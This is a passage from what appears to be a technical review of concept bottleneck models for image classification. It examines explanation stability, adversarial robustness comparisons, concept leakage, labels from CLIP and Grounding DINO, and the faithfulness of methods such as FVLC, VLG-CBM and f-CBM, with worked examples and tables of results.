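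A norm of 14.3 is possible but would be undesirable. If it were the true flip distance for a picture, a user could completely reverse any 200 of the 312 concepts without changing the prediction, since $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$. Sridhar regards this as security, but it would also make users' corrections almost useless. The figure is probably too high here as well. Many of the 312 attributes are alternatives, such as different colours for the same wing, so real birds of different species differ in far fewer than 200 of them.

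Sridhar also shows two photographs of albatrosses in which altered pixels fool the ordinary model but not SPECTRA. Two photographs are too few to show whether this protection holds for images in general.

The results are also very sensitive to the weight. Raising it by 16%, from 0.079 to 0.092, increases the norm 120-fold and lowers accuracy by more than ten points. Sridhar calls this a phase transition and recommends a value inside it. The transition resembles the jump in the cosine example. A weight that has to be right to within a few percent is unlikely to suit another dataset.

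### A tuning procedure

A safer procedure starts from targets that people can interpret, such as keeping accuracy within one point of the vanilla model's and having at least four of the five leading concepts stay in the top five after a given disturbance. The natural choice for $k$ is the number of concepts that users see, because the stability of those concepts is what matters to them.

The next step is to draw trade-off curves of accuracy against measured overlap, not against the loss terms. Gradient lengths can provide the starting weights, and each weight should then vary over a wide range, with several seeds per setting. A setting is worth keeping only if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Even if one accepts Sridhar's norms, this test rules out three of the nine settings (0, 0.092 and 1.0). Someone who wants at least the accuracy of the unpenalised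 model would then choose 0.075, with a norm of 0.84, rather than 0.083.

These curves don't carry over from one dataset to another. When Feng and colleagues varied the weight that makes their models rely on different concepts, greater diversity generally reduced concept accuracy somewhat. By one measure of diversity, the trade-off was sharper on CUB than on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. A penalty on leakage would add another weight and another curve.

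After choosing the weights on validation images, one should test the model on new images and new kinds of disturbance, because it may have learned to resist only the noise used in training. Yan and colleagues train with regions replaced by blurred content and noise, but test by filling regions with a flat average colour. For a model trained on random noise, the blur and fog in the corruption test of Uyterlinde and colleagues would be new disturbances. The tests should also include attacks on the concept scores, which *Interpretable but Fragile?* identifies as the weak point.

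The last check, a variant of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's removal test, is whether removing the important concepts still changes the prediction. For each test image, one sets the concepts shown in the explanation to their average values and records whether the predicted class changes, then repeats this with the same number of randomly chosen concepts. This control matters because, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points out, a drop after deletion can also come from giving the model unfamiliar input. If the head ignores the concepts, neither kind of removal has any effect. In the earlier bedroom example, removing the top-scoring "indoor" and "table" would also change nothing, revealing that the explanation lists the wrong concepts.

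*CBM-Bench* (2026) applies a similar test to several models, deleting concepts in order of their effect on the correct class. Most models lost accuracy sharply after only a few deletions. On Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, several kept some accuracy after many deletions, probably because of the offsets in the class head. SPECTRA's penalty makes a head more likely to rely on those offsets.

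Yan and colleagues provide evidence that a removal test can detect problems other measures miss. On CUB, a version of EA-CBM trained only to locate its evidence put the strongest evidence for a concept in the right place 98.2% of the time. But hiding that place lowered the concept's score more than hiding a similar area elsewhere on the bird in only 66.6% of cases. Adding a loss term that rewards this difference raised the 66.6% to 96.1% and hardly changed location accuracy.

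## Comparison with the standard classifier

A removal test checks a concept model's explanation against the model's own predictions. But many users are choosing between a concept model and a standard classifier, or already use a standard classifier. They need to know how often the two models agree, and whether adding a concept layer makes predictions more or less stable.

### Accuracy and agreement

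FVLC is trained to match the vanilla model. Lai and colleagues report the standard classifier's accuracy but not how often it agrees with either concept model. On CIFAR-10, the standard classifier is right on 88.80% of test images and the vanilla model on 86.32%, so the two disagree on between 2.5% and 24.9% of images. Disagreement is lowest if the standard classifier gets every image right that the vanilla model does, and both make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. It is highest, at 11.20% + 13.68%, if they are never wrong on the same image.

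The two models probably disagree on well under 24.9% of images, because they use the same backbone and will tend to misclassify the same images. But accuracy alone can't determine the disagreement rate, and the range of possible rates widens as accuracy falls. On Places365, both models are wrong more than half the time, so they could disagree on anywhere from 4.9% of images to all of them.

Copying the vanilla model does not remove this disagreement. If FVLC disagrees with the vanilla model on 3% of images, and the vanilla model disagrees with the standard classifier on 10%, then FVLC disagrees with the standard classifier on 7% to 13%.

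A measured value for FVLC's closeness of prediction would be more informative than accuracy. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' class probabilities for an image is at most 0.01, the probability of any class can differ by at most about 7 percentage points. So if either model's top class leads the next by more than about 14 points, both models must choose the same class.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports agreement separately from accuracy, though it compares a model with a rule based on the model's own concepts. The rule reduces each concept score to "present" or "absent" and chooses the class whose list of concepts differs from the result in the fewest places. In one configuration, the rule and the model almost never agreed. Training had skipped the model's own class head, which therefore predicted at chance level, so the low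 agreement was not evidence about the concepts. An agreement rate is useful only alongside the accuracy of both predictors.

High agreement can also be uninformative, because a linear concept model can often copy a standard classifier exactly. The standard classifier used by Lai and colleagues puts a single linear layer on the backbone features, so its class scores are $A\,b(x)$, leaving out the offsets. The vanilla model's class scores are $W_FW_c\,b(x)$. If the rows of $W_F$ are linearly independent, the concept layer

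$$W_c' = W_c+W_F^{\top}(W_FW_F^{\top})^{-1}(A-W_FW_c)$$

gives $W_FW_c'=A$, and so the same predictions as the standard classifier on every image. On CIFAR-10, with 128 concepts for 10 classes, the bottleneck is therefore wide enough to reach 88.80%. The vanilla model falls short because its training fits the concept scores to CLIP's similarities, and nothing keeps the scores from $W_c'$ close to those. As the random concept scores of Schmalwasser and colleagues also showed, matching a standard classifier does not require accurate concepts.

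### Reconstructing a network's outputs from concepts

Some methods keep the standard classifier and explain it with concepts found inside it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods that do this without concept labels. Each finds directions in the network's feature space, treats each direction as a concept, and estimates each concept's importance to each class.

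Their test is whether someone could recompute the network's output from the explanation. Let $s_{ik}(x)$ be how strongly image $x$ shows concept $k$ of class $i$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ the importance of that concept. The reconstructed class score is

$$\hat y_i(x)=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,s_{ik}(x).$$

Kumar and Ahuja compare these scores with the network's own across all classes. They also convert both sets of scores to probabilities, $\hat p$ and $p$, and compute the distance $\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

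The test uses a plain weighted sum because that is the arithmetic a reader would do with the explanation. Earlier tests used more complicated reconstructions. One trained an extra network with about a million parameters to turn the concepts back into features, so a good result could come from that network rather than from the explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure on explanations whose quality they already knew, for a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. An explanation built from the network's own final-layer weights had zero error, as it should. They then kept the concept directions but replaced the importances with random numbers. The reconstruction still matched the network's top class for 97.5% of images, but the probability distance was 0.862.

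These results are compatible because the top class can stay the same even if it loses nearly all its probability. Suppose the network gives one class 90% and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others. If the reconstruction gives that class 4% and spreads the remaining 96% evenly over the others, the top class is the same but the distance is 0.86. Agreement on the top class is therefore more informative than similar accuracy, but it doesn't rule out large errors in the probabilities.

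The seven existing methods showed the same pattern. With five concepts per class, four of them matched the network's top class on at least 98.9% of images, but their probability distances ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. The other three had distances of at least 0.878. The best of the seven was a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the network's features from a small number of active units. In a separate test of estimating age from face photographs, the estimates from its rebuilt features differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, although their measure covers only the network's final layer.

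### When the concept model replaces the network

Kumar and Ahuja exclude concept bottleneck models from their comparison because these models replace the original network. If the class head is linear, an explanation that lists every concept with its weight, and any offset, has zero reconstruction error for the same reason that it has zero infidelity.

In practice, users see only a few concepts, and the same measure can show how much those concepts leave out. In the earlier bedroom example, the class scores are 20 for "bedroom" and 10 for "kitchen", so the model is almost certain of "bedroom". The two concepts shown have zero weight, so reconstructing the prediction from them gives each class a probability of 50%. The distance is 0.50, the largest possible from an even split between two classes.

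The importance of disagreement with the standard classifier depends on which model makes the decisions. If a hospital switches to a concept model, the concepts explain the new model's diagnoses, and disagreement with the old network is a problem only when the new model is wrong. If the hospital keeps the old network and displays the concept model's scores beside its diagnoses, then whenever the models disagree, the concepts explain a different diagnosis from the one on the screen. Even when the models agree, they may base the diagnosis on different evidence.

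Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests, because deletion can give the model unfamiliar input and because it is unclear how to remove one concept without affecting others. Unfamiliar input matters less for the removal test described earlier, which changes only the scores that enter a linear class head, though the altered scores may still be a combination that no real image would produce.

### Conflicting evidence on stability

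Two models that give the same prediction for every possible image, including noisy ones, are equally stable. A concept model can therefore be more stable than a standard classifier only if their predictions differ on some images.

The standard classifier doesn't use concept names, so replacing them with synonyms has no effect on its output. Five of the seven tests that Lai and colleagues ran on FVLC change only the wording or the text embeddings, and the standard classifier's relative output change would be zero in all five. The concept layer can therefore offer an advantage only when the image changes.

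Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, found that concept models were more robust than a standard network under some conditions. The standard network was a convolutional network with the same layers, trained only on class labels. They used projected gradient descent to find pixel changes that would make each model misclassify the image. On CUB, the standard network was more accurate on unaltered images and when pixel values changed by at most 0.001. At 0.005, the concept model with sequentially trained stages was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the standard network and 9.0 points more accurate than the jointly trained concept model.

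Adversarial training reversed the result. On CUB, the standard network was then about 9 points more accurate under attack than the concept models, and it also did better against two kinds of attack not used in training. These results don't support the paper's broader conclusion that concept models defend better against a range of attacks.

Rasheed and colleagues attribute the original advantage to concepts filtering out irrelevant detail. A model's sensitivity is the length of the gradient of its output with respect to the image. By the chain rule, a concept bottleneck model's gradient combines how fast the concept scores change with the image and how fast the class scores change with the concepts. Rasheed and colleagues argue that filtering must make this gradient smaller than a standard network's.

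The chain rule does not imply this. If a change to the image moves a concept score by 0.01 but the class head multiplies that score by 100, the class score moves by 1. The standard network in the experiments had the same two parts, with a layer as narrow as the concept layer, so compression alone can't explain the difference, but training on concept labels might.

The successful attacks on concepts by Sinha and colleagues don't contradict this finding. They held the predicted class fixed and compared concept models only with one another, so their results don't show whether a concept layer makes predictions less stable than those of a standard classifier.

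Both results can be true of the same model, because concepts can change along directions that hardly affect the class. When Sinha and colleagues tested a jointly trained model on CUB, an attack that did not target the concept scores erased only 1% of the concepts, while one that targeted them erased 66%. An attack aimed only at the class, like that of Rasheed and colleagues, would not reveal most of this weakness.

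On CUB, sequential training was more robust than joint training in both papers. On the knee X-rays, however, the attack that both adds and removes concepts shifted the scores more in the sequential model (1.06 on average) than in the joint one (0.57).

### Testing both models with an image generator

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Hanwei Zhang and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by giving a standard classifier and a concept model the same altered images. The images came from a generator, which they modified as follows.

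1. The generator starts from a latent code, a list of random numbers that determines the picture, and turns it into intermediate features.
2. An encoder converts these features into a concept vector, with a pair of numbers for each concept that indicates whether it is present or absent.
3. A decoder converts the concept vector back into features, and the rest of the generator produces the image.

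Zhang and colleagues could then disturb the image either by adding noise to the latent code, which changes the picture gradually, or by swapping the two numbers in some of the pairs, which flips those concepts. Flipping a concept changes part of the generated image, such as the colour of a wing, but does not directly edit the concept scores inside the classifier.

The standard classifier was a ResNet-50, and the concept model used the same backbone with a concept layer added after training. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each model's predicted class changed, which they call the prediction flip rate. They also recorded how many of the generator's concepts flipped and how far the concept model's own concept vector moved. The table gives prediction flip rates on CUB with 15 concepts. The p-values are corrected for testing nine disturbances.

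| Disturbance | Standard classifier | Concept model | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise of 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The concept model was less stable than the standard classifier under all nine disturbances, but only the difference with five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after the correction. Even that evidence is weak, because the five samples of 200 images in each comparison came from one pool and could overlap. The samples also capture variation between images but not between training runs.

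It is also unclear whether a low flip rate is desirable when concepts change. A bird with five of its 15 attributes reversed may look like another species, in which case a good classifier should change its prediction.

Movement in the concept model's own concept vector predicted class changes better than the number of flipped concepts did. Latent noise of 0.5 flipped about three of the generator's concepts on average, moved the vector by 4.1, and changed 88% of the model's predictions. Deliberately flipping five concepts moved the vector by 3.6 and changed 80% of predictions.

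#### Guarantees and attacks

Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing to find how large a disturbance each model could provably withstand. For latent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of noisy images assigned to the most common class and the runner-up. The smoothed prediction cannot change within a radius of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

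where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and shares of 90% and 10%, for example, the radius is 0.128. In practice, the calculation uses cautious estimates of both shares from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. On CUB with $\sigma=0.1$, the average radius was 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the concept model, and the standard classifier's smoothed predictions were also more accurate.

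For concepts, the noise flips each one independently with a fixed probability, and the guarantee is expressed as a number of flips. This test showed almost nothing on CUB because almost no image had a guarantee against even one flip. At a flip probability of 0.1, the average guarantee was 0.002 flips for the standard classifier and 0.001 for the concept model. At that probability, a guarantee against one flip requires the leading class to receive more than 94.4% of all votes if a single rival class takes the rest.

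A gradient-based attack on the whole system, including the generator, gave a different picture. The table shows how many predictions on CUB survived.

| What the attack changed | Size of attack | Standard classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

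The concept model resisted attacks on the latent code better than the standard classifier did, but it resisted attacks on the concepts less well. If each figure comes from 200 images, as in the other tests, the three-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the differences of 15.5 and 11.5 points are probably real.

Oddly, the concept model did better against latent attacks but slightly worse under random latent noise. It may be more stable only in the worst case, or its gradients may be less useful to an attacker, as may be true of the knee X-ray model of Sinha and colleagues. Less useful gradients could also explain the advantage that Rasheed and colleagues found before adversarial training.

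#### Similar classes

The similarity of the classes affected the stability of predictions under noise more than the concept layer did. Zhang and colleagues studied this on RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes, such as animals and vehicles, with 18 attributes. Latent noise of 0.5 changed no predictions in either model. They then repeated the test after adding classes that were either similar to the original ten or clearly different.

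| Added classes | Standard classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 different | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 different | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 similar | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 similar | 9.9% | 7.4% |

Adding similar classes raised the flip rates roughly tenfold, and the concept model was then more stable than the standard classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful for telling similar classes apart. However, the concept model was less stable on CUB, where all 200 classes are birds. It was also less stable when they replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with DenseNet-161. With ten similar classes added, the same noise changed 9.1% of the standard classifier's predictions and 12.2% of the concept model's. Similar classes therefore reduced stability on both backbones, but which model was more stable depended on the backbone.

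The number of concepts had no consistent effect on which model was more stable. When ten concepts were flipped, the concept model's flip rate fell from 9.3% with a list of 27 concepts to 3.1% with a list of 36, while the standard classifier's rate fell from 9.4% to 2.7%. The standard classifier doesn't use the list, so most of this change must come from the generated images.

All these tests use generated images, and real photographs may give different results. Zhang and colleagues also kept only images on which the two models initially agreed. This makes the starting comparison fair, but it leaves out every image on which the choice of model already changes the prediction. Both models used frozen backbones, as FVLC does, but neither was trained for stability, so the results don't show how FVLC would compare with a standard classifier.

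## Whether stable concepts mean what their names say

FVLC's four conditions compare positions in the concept list and class probabilities, neither of which depends on the concepts' names. Suppose someone swaps the names "surgery" and "semiconductor plant" in the vanilla model's list without changing any weights. A concept layer that met the conditions before the swap still meets them with the same thresholds, even though its top concept for an operating theatre is now "semiconductor plant".

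The label-free pipeline can attach a name to the wrong thing without anyone intending it, because its concept labels come from CLIP. If CLIP gives high "surgery" scores to anything with green cloth, the vanilla model learns to detect green cloth. FVLC then copies that detector, which improves its score on similarity of explanation.

### Leakage

A correctly named concept can still mislead if its score carries extra information about the class. For example, two equally common bird species might both have black wings. The concept "black wings" is then true of every picture, so it can't help tell the species apart, and a model with no other concept should be right half the time. But if the model gives 0.9 to every picture of the first species and 0.7 to every picture of the second, a class head that predicts the first species whenever the score is above 0.8 will get every picture right.

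This model is excellent by the usual measures. Its class accuracy is 100%, and so is its concept accuracy when any score above 0.5 counts as "present". Noise of less than 0.1 on the score never changes the prediction. Yet the model does not tell the two species apart by whether the bird has black wings. If a user corrects the score for a bird of the second species from 0.7 to its true value of 1, the model wrongly predicts the first species.

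One remedy is a "hard" concept model, whose class head receives only whether each concept is present. In the example, accuracy would drop to 50%, as it should. On real data, the loss in accuracy can be small. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.3% accuracy on CUB for a hard model and 67.5% for a "soft" one, which passes probabilities to the class head. On CIFAR-100, the hard model reaches 38.0% and the soft one 39.3%.

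*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* uses the same idea as a test. It trains one linear classifier on the continuous scores and another on the rounded ones, and uses the difference in accuracy to measure the information lost by rounding. The black-wing model would lose 50 points. Not all such losses are leakage, though, since a score of 0.6 may accurately reflect a half-hidden wing. Rounding also doesn't help when a concept has the wrong name.

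### Accuracy from meaningless concepts

With enough concepts, the names hardly matter for accuracy. The construction by Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that random concept scores can reproduce a standard classifier's predictions. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much accuracy a random layer loses when it has fewer concepts than the backbone has features. Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number of concepts and $w$ the weights with which a standard classifier computes one class score. If the concept layer consists of random normal numbers, the best linear class head reproduces that score with an expected squared error of at most

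$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\lVert w\rVert_2^2\quad\text{for }k<d,$$

and exactly zero for $k\ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The class head can recover only the part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by the $k$ random rows, and on average this part has a share $k/d$ of its squared length.

The vanilla model for Places365 has 2,202 concepts on a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features. Because there are more concepts than features, a random layer of that size would lose no information if the class head could use every concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that far fewer random concepts may be enough, because real features tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, established methods with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same size.

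In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained linear concept models on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, after replacing the concept list with strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" and, separately, with vocabulary from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both versions reached more than 85% accuracy, so accuracy can't show whether the concept names are right. They attribute this to the fact that two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, which lets the model act as an ordinary linear classifier. Changing a concept score still changes the prediction, however, so their conclusion that such models ignore the concept layer entirely goes too far.

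They recommend adding a nonlinear step to the concept layer. With this step, replacing sensible concepts with random words lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. The model reached 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must still get around 60% with random words, where guessing would give 1%. The step makes bad concepts easier to notice, but the model keeps most of the accuracy that its concepts don't explain.

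They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept similarities into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and at most $\ln 100\approx4.61$. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for sensible concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the human-made bird attributes averaged 4.31 and the Roman law concepts 4.49. The check can flag a list that is clearly unsuitable for the dataset, but it can't detect a single misnamed concept.

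### Labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues address both problems with a model called VLG-CBM. To get better labels, they replace CLIP's similarity scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever is described in a text prompt.

1. A language model lists visual features for each class, as in the label-free pipeline.
2. For each training image, the detector looks for the features on the list for that image's class. A concept counts as present if a box for it exceeds a confidence threshold.
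3. Concepts that never get a box drop out, which removes non-visual ones such as "loud music".
4. The concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. Some training images are crops of a single box, with only that box's concept marked as present.
5. A sparse linear class head learns the classes from the concept scores.

To limit leakage, they restrict the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. They relax the sparsity penalty until the class head is near the target, then delete the smallest weights to hit it exactly. With five concepts per class, the accuracies were:

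| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit usually separates real concepts from random ones, but in the last row the random layer beats the label-free model by 15 points and comes within seven points of VLG-CBM. The backbone had already learned to recognise these 200 species, so almost any combination of its features probably distinguishes some of them. Lai and colleagues used the same kind of backbone for FVLC on CUB.

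Limiting the number of concepts also does not limit how much each one leaks. The black-wing model needs only one concept, and all of its accuracy above chance comes from leakage.

A more certain benefit of the limit is that the short list a user sees is nearly the whole explanation. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in several models for CUB, 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, compared with 49% of the label-free model's. This matters for FVLC's list of highest-scoring concepts too, because keeping five concepts stable achieves little if half the decisions depend on others.

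The detector's labels may themselves contain leakage. Because the detector looks only for features listed for the image's own class, a feature's label depends on the class as well as the image. If GPT-3 lists "a short beak" for sparrows but not for finches, every finch gets the label "absent", even if its beak is short. The concept layer then learns something closer to "a short beak on a sparrow". Running the detector on every image with every concept would avoid this but take much more computation.

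### Measuring the concepts directly

Accuracy can't show what concepts mean, so Schmalwasser and colleagues evaluate the concept layer without the class head. They call a layer faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts, on the kind of images the model will classify. Unlike FVLC's definition, this one concerns whether concepts match their names, and it is distinct from leakage. They study "post-hoc" models, which add a concept layer to a frozen backbone, and identify two ways the layer can go wrong.

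#### Concepts learned from other images

Some post-hoc models learn their concepts from a separate, richly labelled dataset. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both datasets, but a layer that learned it from fabric patterns can fail on striped animals. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues take a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

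$$J_{\text{task}}\le J_{\text{aux}}+\tfrac12\hat d+\Omega+\lambda_{\text{ideal}}.$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the average absolute concept error on the images of interest, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the same error on the separate dataset. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples. $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the lowest combined error that a single layer can achieve on the two datasets. $\hat d$ measures how much the backbone's features differ between the datasets. It is estimated by training a classifier to tell which dataset an image's features came from. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d\approx2(1-2\epsilon)$.

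If the classifier can only guess, $\epsilon=0.5$ and the term vanishes. The bound adds 0.8 to the error if the classifier is right 90% of the time. For concept scores between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees little once the datasets are easy to tell apart. The bound works better for ranking datasets. On a synthetic task, the correlation between $\hat d$ and the actual errors was above 0.9. Computing $\hat d$ requires no concept labels for the target images.

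They treat $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ as negligible because the concept has the same definition in both datasets. This further assumes that one linear layer can apply that definition to both sets of features, which a shared definition doesn't ensure.

#### Labels with systematic errors

Other post-hoc models, including the label-free model and VLG-CBM, learn from the right images but with machine-made labels. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be these labels and $c^*(x)$ the true ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a layer to its optimum on the machine-made labels, and then ask in which direction the true labels would still pull its weights. For standard losses, that gradient is proportional to

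$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes b(x)\big],$$

the average product of each concept's label error with each backbone feature. The layer is faithful if this is zero, which happens if the labels are right or if their errors are unrelated to the features.

Suppose one feature is 1 for pictures with water and 0 for the rest. Two of four pictures show water, and the labeller wrongly marks a boat in one of them, which shows an empty lake. The error is +1 where the feature is 1, so the product of error and feature averages 1/4 over the four pictures, and the layer learns to count water as evidence of a boat. If the labeller also misses a real boat in the other water picture, that error is −1 and the two errors cancel.

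This leads to two measures, the average size of the label errors and the correlation between those errors and each backbone feature. A layer is at risk when both are large. Computing either requires true concept labels for at least a sample of images, which the label-free method was designed to avoid.

#### Results with known concepts

Elements is a synthetic dataset of objects such as a red striped square, so every concept is known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 36 classes and tested each concept layer with two class heads. One was trained on the layer's own scores, as usual. The other, an oracle head, applied the correct rule from true concepts to classes, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

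| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (label-free model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (label-free model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
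| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

DINOv3 is an image model used here in place of CLIP. Because the head is trained, none of the concept failures show in the class predictions. In the label-free model, the kind that FVLC copies, the concept predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, yet the class predictions are almost perfect. A stable copy of this model would keep both the inaccurate concepts and the accurate classes.

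VLG-CBM has the best concept accuracy of the three machine-labelled models but the worst oracle result. Each picture shows one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from it. Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs, rarely detected the ones that were present. A layer that mostly predicts "absent" is right about most concepts but useless for naming the object, which is a good reason not to rely on average concept accuracy. Results on photographs could be much better, since geometric shapes on a white background are an unfair test for this detector.

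The random-noise row supports the claim that unsystematic errors do little harm, although random flips don't quite satisfy the zero-gradient condition. If a quarter of the labels flip, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so the errors still depend on the concept. The layer learns scores that are closer together than the true labels but in the right order, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives the right answer.

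Two of the proposed measures are less reliable than this table. Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each learned concept's direction in feature space and its true direction. For the layer with random noise, it was only 0.02, about as low as for the layers that failed, even though that layer's concepts were 98% accurate. The second measure, the average correlation between label errors and features, was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it would favour that labeller despite its 4%. The differences are tiny, and a correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are. The oracle head is the most informative test, but it requires knowing the correct rule from concepts to classes.

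### Training against leakage

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* presents f-CBM, which penalises leakage during training. It classifies images, text or both with a CLIP backbone. To measure how much a concept score leaks, the paper uses mutual information $I$, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $c_i$ the concept's label, $\hat c_i$ the model's score, $y$ the class and $H(y)$ the uncertainty about the class, concept-task leakage is

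$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\Big).$$

In the black-wing example, the true concept contains no information about the species and the score determines the species completely, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure, inter-concept leakage, is positive when the scores for two concepts share more information with each other than their labels do.

Mutual information computed by sorting scores into bins has no useful gradient, so f-CBM estimates it with smooth curves fitted around the data points. Its leakage loss is the square of the fraction above, without the cut-off at zero, so it also penalizes a score that contains less information than its label. The weight on this loss rises from zero during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

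The other change is the class head, a one-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network. A linear head multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight, whereas this head passes each score through a learned curve and adds up the results. Plotting the curve shows how a concept contributes. For example, a higher "athletic performance" score might favour the class "Sports" up to a point and then make no further difference. A head that is too simple makes leakage more likely, because training can compensate by packing extra information into the concept scores.

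#### Accuracy and leakage

The paper compares f-CBM with three other models. The independent model trains its class head on the concept labels instead of the model's scores. The label-free model is an adaptation trained jointly, unlike the original. CT-CBM selects a subset of concepts and uses a side path during training to absorb whatever they miss. These are the results with the smaller of two CLIP backbones, on news articles with pictures (N24News, four classes) and on 15 bird species from CUB:

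| | Independent | Label-free | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N24News, accuracy | 97.3% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| N24News, task leakage | 0.027 | 0.388 | 0.377 | 0.005 |
| CUB, accuracy | 66.2% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 79.3% |
| CUB, task leakage | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

On news, f-CBM is about half a point less accurate and leaks far less. On birds, it is much more accurate than the others, but its leakage is only slightly lower than CT-CBM's. With the larger backbone, the independent model leaks less on CUB than f-CBM (0.025 against 0.045), so the paper's statement that f-CBM has by far the lowest leakage on every dataset and backbone is wrong. The independent model's four results on N24News are identical to its results on another dataset, DBpedia, which suggests a copying error.

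When the paper tests the two changes separately on N24News, the new class head halves the concept error and cuts task leakage by 30%. The leakage loss cuts task leakage by 73% and lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points. It also reduces leakage between concepts, which it does not target.

#### Corrections that help

If scores contain only what their names imply, replacing wrong scores with true ones should improve predictions. The paper tests this by correcting concepts one at a time, starting with those that helped most on validation data. Only f-CBM improved consistently. CT-CBM became less accurate, as the black-wing model would. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. The label-free model hardly changed.

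This is the most practical evidence that reducing leakage matters, but it comes from one dataset and one backbone. f-CBM was already at 97.7%, so it could gain at most 2.3 points. The label-free model may also have been at a disadvantage, because its loss doesn't fix the scale of its scores, and replacing a score with a "true" value on a different scale doesn't meaningfully correct it.

No person made any of the corrections. On N24News, both the training labels and the "true" values are similarity scores from CLIP and a text encoder. Leakage here means information in the concept scores beyond what those labels contain, so if the labeller confuses boats with water, a model that learns the same confusion has no leakage. It even benefits from "corrections" that repeat the mistake. f-CBM therefore addresses the extra information in concept scores, but not the systematic label errors that Schmalwasser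 and colleagues describe.

The leakage loss can also miss information spread over two concepts. Suppose two scores rise and fall together over a wide range, but the first is 0.02 higher than the second in one class and 0.02 lower in the other. The difference between the scores determines the class, even though each score alone contains almost no information about it. The inter-concept measure might detect this leakage, but f-CBM does not train on that measure.

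### Looking at the right part of the picture

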